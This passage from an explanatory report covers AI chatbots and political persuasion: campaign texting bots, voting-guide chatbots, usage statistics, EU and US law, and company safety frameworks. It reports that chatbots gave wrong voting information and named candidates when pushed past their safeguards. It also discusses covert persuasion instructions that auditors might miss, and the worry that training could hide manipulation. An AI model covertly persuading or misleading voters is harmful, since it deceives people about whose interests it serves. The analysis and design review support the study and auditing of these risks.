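These figures don't measure whether the conversations changed any votes. To measure that, a campaign would need a control group of voters it hadn't texted. The number of campaigns involved is also unclear. NPR reports that the firms' clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react. Convos, another seller, hoped to work with over 100 campaigns in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July.

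People in the industry disagree about whether this is acceptable. Josh Justice, whose texting company relies on human senders, told NPR that campaigns shouldn't use generative AI to talk to voters, even with a disclaimer. As a competitor, he has a commercial reason to say so. Texting shares the problems of the council's chatbot and adds another, because the voter didn't start the conversation. The bot may also write in the candidate's voice, and the voter's replies can shape the campaign's next message to them.

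### Chatbots as voting guides

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that voters also went to general-purpose chatbots on their own initiative, and that some asked the chatbots to choose a candidate for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by the 61 candidates for governor. People who had used AI this way said they voted with more confidence.

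McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a consulting firm tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit in October and found that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

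Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

NPR's reporters also tested five chatbots, and four produced a list of candidates to vote for when pushed. The test shows that users can get past the safeguards by pushing, but not how often ordinary users do so or whether they follow the advice.

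Nobody appears to have instructed these chatbots to persuade anyone, so most philosophical accounts would not call the errors manipulation. The errors can still affect an election, because a voter who believes a false registration deadline may miss the chance to vote. The experiments on persuasion would record no effect in such a case, since the voter's opinions have not changed.

Campaigns can also influence chatbots' answers from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots prefer, such as bullet points. Velez told the paper that chatbots probably favour candidates who say more in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. A voter would then get a slanted answer even though the chatbot's company never intended one. In the basic-income paper, Velez and colleagues suggest that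 biased sources could have larger effects than their hidden instruction did.

### How rarely people raise elections

The best public figures on how often such conversations happen come from Anthropic. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

| Subject of US conversations with Claude | Late September 2026 | Election Day 2026 |
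|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | No figure given |

In the September sample, 0.01% is about 25 conversations. Requests that broke the company's rules on elections made up 0.002%, or about five. Percentages based on so few conversations are rough, but the requests were clearly rare.

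Other data agree that elections were a small subject for most of the year. Velez and colleagues classified 0.7% of the conversations on their own service in August and September as being about the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses a separate Anthropic dataset from April and May, in which politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. (The half a percent is much lower than the 5.75% above because the earlier dataset counts only conversations mainly about politics.)

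Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as in September. In states that held a primary in May, they had already risen by about 20%. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity reached just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote, but that figure covers all of the company's products and isn't directly comparable.

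Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as elections for judges and votes on local measures. Voters know least about these contests and have few other sources of information. A vote on a congestion charge would be one such contest. An average over all conversations and months could therefore seriously understate a chatbot's influence on a small local vote in the final week of the campaign.

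The figures come from the company's analysis of its own product, and outsiders can't check how it classified the conversations. Claude's users may also differ from those of ChatGPT, which has many more.

### Whether experiments overstate the risk

Long before chatbots, experiments often found larger effects on opinion than researchers could detect in ordinary life. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland wrote a paper about this discrepancy. The current dispute is over whether the discrepancy makes AI persuasion a minor problem.

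Simon argues that the need to get people's attention greatly limits the danger, because getting attention is harder than persuading. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuasion by LLM costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would help a campaign, but it is much smaller than one might expect from software that can talk to thousands of people at once. Velez and colleagues also conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

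Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90% of this spending. They lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked.

This is the weakest part of the case. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error would hide a one-point effect. Most of the experiments also tested conversations with a chatbot, not AI-generated advertisements. His evidence on foreign propaganda is more relevant. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, described five operations. None had gained much of an audience, and some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

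Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beats experts in arranged conversations. The two views are compatible because a typed argument with a paid listener tests only part of a canvasser's job.

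People on the other side of the dispute point to close elections, where a small effect on many people can change more votes than a large effect on a few. Suppose 100,000 people vote on the congestion charge. If 1,000 of them use the council's openly persuasive chatbot and it has the 21-point effect from the basic-income experiment, support rises by 210 votes. If 40,000 use a general assistant whose operator has covertly instructed it to persuade them, and it has the one-point effect, support rises by 400 votes. The numbers of users are invented, and the one-point effect is so uncertain that the true increase in the second case could be zero or nearly 1,500 votes.

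The example also shows why neither side can settle the matter with one kind of evidence. Survey experiments measure the effect of a conversation on the people who have it, while usage figures show how many people have one. The field experiment measured both, but only for one topic, one instruction and eight weeks. Reported cases can show which methods people have tried, such as false identities on Reddit, but can't provide either number.

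Growing use could quickly change the calculation. The Election Day figures suggest that many people now ask chatbots political questions when they have a vote to cast, so an operator no longer needs to steer them towards the subject. Velez and colleagues accept that opportunities for persuasion may grow, but point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade. Voters who ask about an obscure judge may be an exception.

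Stronger training might produce bigger effects, though this worry is more speculative. Velez and colleagues think a company would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully to get such effects, and that either would make the company easier to catch. That may be too optimistic, because the reward model in the British experiments improved persuasion by choosing among ordinary-looking replies, and much of its gain didn't come from adding more claims. Nobody has tested whether similar training could strengthen covert persuasion without making it more noticeable.

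The last disagreement is over what outsiders could observe. Changes in opinion are hard to trace to a private conversation, but Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Auditors could therefore send the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. This would probably have caught the change in Grok's replies. It might not catch an instruction like the one in the basic-income experiment, which told the chatbot to argue for the policy with some people and against it with others, depending on what each already believed. Auditors could miss it if they used only new accounts with no history. They would need accounts with different recorded opinions, and enough conversations on each to notice a sentence or two that appeared in about 3% of them.

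## Laws, company rules and design checklists

An auditor who finds a hidden argument in a chatbot's replies still needs a rule that forbids it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Article 5 bans some manipulative systems, and Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The original proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques, such as images flashed too briefly to notice. Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

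The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
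4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If the council were in the EU, its fabricating chatbot would meet the first two conditions, and probably the third if the invented asthma figure changed how residents voted on the charge. It would most likely not meet the fourth. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A congestion charge costs most drivers a modest sum, and a later council can repeal it. An official could therefore order a chatbot to invent health statistics without breaking Article 5.

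Unlike most philosophical accounts of manipulation, the ban doesn't require anyone to intend it. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training text or because people rate them more highly. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which the hidden-influence view leaves out. A system that makes something up by mistake may not count as deceptive under the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

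The Commission is more permissive than Breakey about well-meant manipulation. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This follows from the fourth condition, but it doesn't protect the smoker's interest in knowing how the chatbot influenced her.

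A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Serious debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the first ban. Both bans require significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues observe that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think developers should also test for harm in the process, since a model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe before release. They also count outcomes that fall short of significant harm, partly because harm that is slight for each person may add up to a large harm for society. But a high threshold makes sense for a ban with such heavy penalties. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission concludes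 that authorities should read the bans narrowly. A ban on every guilt trip would cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. (Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all, so a council might pay nothing.)

According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, amendments in 2026 banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child abuse material, but neither ban concerns persuasion.

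### The duty to reveal an AI

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the same amendments did not change, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty falls on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. A council that commissioned its own chatbot and put its name on it would be the provider. If the council used a supplier's ready-made chatbot, the supplier would have to build in the notice.

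The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets out what counts as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The notice "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough if people see it by the first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, nor does calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs". One clear notice will usually do, but providers will probably need to add reminders where people are vulnerable or want advice on health or money. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

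Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and a help desk open to the public doesn't qualify. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a notice does not make a chatbot less persuasive. It does protect people from impersonation, and would have revealed to Reddit users that the trauma counsellor was software.

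Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for. A shopper would then learn that a sales agent works for a particular business, but not that the business has told it to disparage competitors. A court might reject this requirement, because the guidelines aren't binding and the article itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

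The duty in Article 50(1) also doesn't apply if a campaign worker properly reviews and sends each reply that an AI drafts, because the European Commission treats the worker as the one talking to the voter. Duerr and Gloor imagined persuasive software working this way. It isn't enough that a person could step in. A similar exception covers AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, which needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The council could therefore post an AI-drafted leaflet to every household without a label, as long as an official had checked it and the council took editorial responsibility.

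The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore fall outside the Act and be governed instead by research ethics and data protection law.

Article 50 requires little of the slanted chatbot. The council would add a line stating that the help service is an AI, and could leave the system prompt unchanged. Complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects. In its earlier guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as explaining the system's objectives and giving relevant, accurate information. The slanted chatbot doesn't fit that description, but the Act has no rule against such persuasion when it doesn't cause significant harm.

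### Political advertising and sales

Since October 2025, EU Regulation 2024/900 has required political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to choose who would see an advertisement, readers must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind them, including any use of AI.

The regulation also restricts the data that online political advertisers can use to target people. They can use only data collected from those people, and only with their explicit consent. They can't profile people using the most sensitive kinds of data, including health, religion and political opinions, or target anyone more than a year below voting age.

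None of this requires an advertisement to be true, and as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. Suppose a campaign group buys online advertisements for the congestion charge and also runs a chatbot. The group must explain why a driver saw its advertisement. But if the same driver tells the chatbot about his delivery business, the chatbot can build its next argument around that without any explanation, although general data protection law still applies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the regulation's logic to chatbots, but strict rules can also drive out legitimate messages. Google and Meta stopped running political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, objecting that the regulation was unworkable.

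Sellers face a stricter standard than campaigners. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive sales methods even if they cause no significant harm. Authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The shop assistant in the e-book experiment could be challenged on that basis because it talked down unsponsored books. The council's chatbot gives a similarly slanted account of a public policy, but the directive doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't selling anything.

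### Two American rules

The United States has no general federal law that requires chatbots to identify themselves. A California law in force since July 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would cover a campaign that used a bot posing as a volunteer to text voters false claims. It would not cover a disclosed bot that misleads people, or an undisclosed bot that makes only honest arguments.

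The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce under a law that long predates AI. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can't excuse its chatbot's false claims by saying that nobody wrote them. The power covers business, so it doesn't extend to a candidate's chatbot that misleads voters about a policy.

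### What AI companies forbid and what they measure

AI companies' own rules cover more countries than any of these laws, because they apply wherever the products are sold. Usage policies and behaviour rules forbid particular conduct. Risk frameworks set capability levels at which a company promises extra safeguards.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that the framework now covered only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions.

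Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. The company's trial of Gemini 3 Pro grew out of this work, and Google reported that the model had not reached the threshold.

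In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood.

The small effect of covert persuasion in the basic-income experiment somewhat supports OpenAI's decision. Still, Google DeepMind's choice seems better, because a company that no longer has to measure a capability may not notice when it becomes dangerous. The difference narrowed in 2025, when all three companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess their most capable models for risks including harmful manipulation. However, frameworks built around severe harm will not affect a chatbot that slants a local vote.

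The usage policies come closer to covering that case. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic dropped a similar general ban in September 2025 and now forbids political uses that are deceptive or that target particular voters. OpenAI's rule might prevent the council from running even the open chatbot. Anthropic's rule would allow the open chatbot and forbid the slanted one, but someone has to judge which one the council is running. A blanket ban is easier to enforce, but it also blocks honest advocacy.

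Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should take it as a warning sign if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The rule combines Klenk's concern for reasons with Susser and colleagues' concern about secrecy. OpenAI's behaviour rules in 2025 were narrower. They allowed general persuasive writing about politics, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

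A written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims when the prompt allowed it to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its risk framework.

### What each rule leaves out

| Rule | Concealment | Falsehood | Use of personal data | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
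| AI Act, Article 5 | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Required |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | That it is an AI, not its purpose | No | No | Not required |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsor and targeting of advertisements | No | Yes | Not required |
| California bot law | That it is a bot | Only if the bot hides what it is | No | Not required |
| FTC's power over deception | Omissions that matter to buyers | Yes, in commerce | Only if the seller misleads people about it | Not required |
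| Google DeepMind's threshold | No | No | No | Severe and large-scale |

The largest gaps in these rules concern concealed purpose and political falsehood. A chatbot that discloses that it is an AI can still hide whose interests it serves, and it can give voters invented figures as long as serious harm is unlikely. Lawmakers could close the first gap fairly easily by requiring operators to disclose a chatbot's persuasive instructions. The second gap is much harder to close because someone has to decide what is false.

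### Standards of truthfulness

Before chatbots were in wide use, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to decide this. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The asthma figure would count, since a model with web search could have found that no such study exists, but a reasonable traffic forecast that turned out wrong would not. The minimum standard could rise as models improved.

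They considered two alternatives. Under the first, a system would break the rules only if its falsehood did damage, much as Article 5 now requires. They rejected this because tracing the damage is difficult and expensive, and people may never realise that a system deceived them. The second was honesty, meaning that a system states only what it believes. That requires a test of what an AI believes, and it creates a loophole they called "strategic delusion". If a falsehood brings rewards, training might produce a system that believes it and so passes the honesty test.

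Adjudicators would apply the standard to individual statements that someone had challenged, and certifiers would apply it to whole systems, testing them before and after release. Industry or governments could set up these institutions. Certifiers could check whether a system is instructed to use only accurate claims, since that instruction sharply weakened a model's case for conspiracy theories.

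The main difficulty, which Evans and colleagues raised themselves, is that nobody knows everything that is true, so any adjudicator will make mistakes. Worse, a government or party could take over the adjudicator and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest adjudicator might prevent today's opinions from being revised. Evans and colleagues answered that the rules should target only egregious untruths, leave systems free to propose unconventional theories and avoid tying adjudicators closely to past rulings.

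These limits only partly solve the problem. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in three countries, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the models and how much to the fact-checking. An adjudicator would face the same doubt in every contested case. It could more reliably judge claims about whether a document exists or what it contains, such as an invented study or a wrong registration deadline. In the council's case, the officials who back the charge should not help choose who judges claims about it.

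Free speech is a separate objection, and it would apply even if the adjudicator never made a mistake. Political argument has strong legal protection, which in the United States covers many false statements. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on free speech grounds. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a political case is still expressing a view, so a rule that restricts the chatbot also restricts that person.

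Evans and colleagues replied that the standard would bind only AI systems, so people could still say whatever they liked. People may also care less about protecting an AI's right to lie than a person's. The reply is convincing for a chatbot that composes thousands of conversations nobody has read. It is less convincing for a campaigner who uses an AI to put her own opinion into words. Lawmakers could separate the two as the EU does in Article 50, by exempting text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for. Disclosure rules are also easier to defend than bans, because the speaker can still make any argument. The council's objection is the weakest, because free speech mainly protects citizens from the government, and the council is part of it.

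Even a perfect standard of truthfulness would not catch what the slanted chatbot leaves out.

### A design review for the council's chatbot

Designers can deal with omissions that a regulator would struggle to define, because they decide what goes into the system. *Say the Right Thing Right* (Smiley, Schilder and colleagues, 2017) uses one text-generation system as a case study to identify and classify ethical issues, and offers an early checklist for designers to review their own systems. At that time, designers could often inspect the rules behind each sentence. A review of an LLM also has to cover its prompt, training and a sample of its conversations.

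For the slanted chatbot, a review in the same spirit might go as follows.

| Question | What the reviewers would find | What the council could change |
|---|---|---|
| Who could lose by believing it? | Shopkeepers, and people who have to drive to work | Have it give the costs along with the benefits |
| What is missing from its sources? | The study of city-centre shops | Add the study, and publish the full list of sources |
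| What does it do with personal details? | It uses remarks about family to choose arguments | Use them only to explain exemptions, then delete them |
| What do residents know about its purpose? | They think it is a neutral help service | State the council's aim before the first reply |
| How does it choose between replies? | By how much support each is likely to win | Score replies for accuracy and balance instead |
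| Who reads the conversations? | Nobody | Give an outsider a weekly sample and the power to switch it off |

The fifth question matters most because a system that still rewards support will tend to undo the other changes. For instance, it might mention the shop study, but in the wording that is easiest to ignore.

In a voluntary review, the officials who want the charge would be answering questions about their own campaign, and nothing would oblige them to act on the answers. They could make the review harder to ignore by publishing it before the launch, along with the system prompt and scoring rules, and giving the charge's opponents a few weeks to test the chatbot against it.
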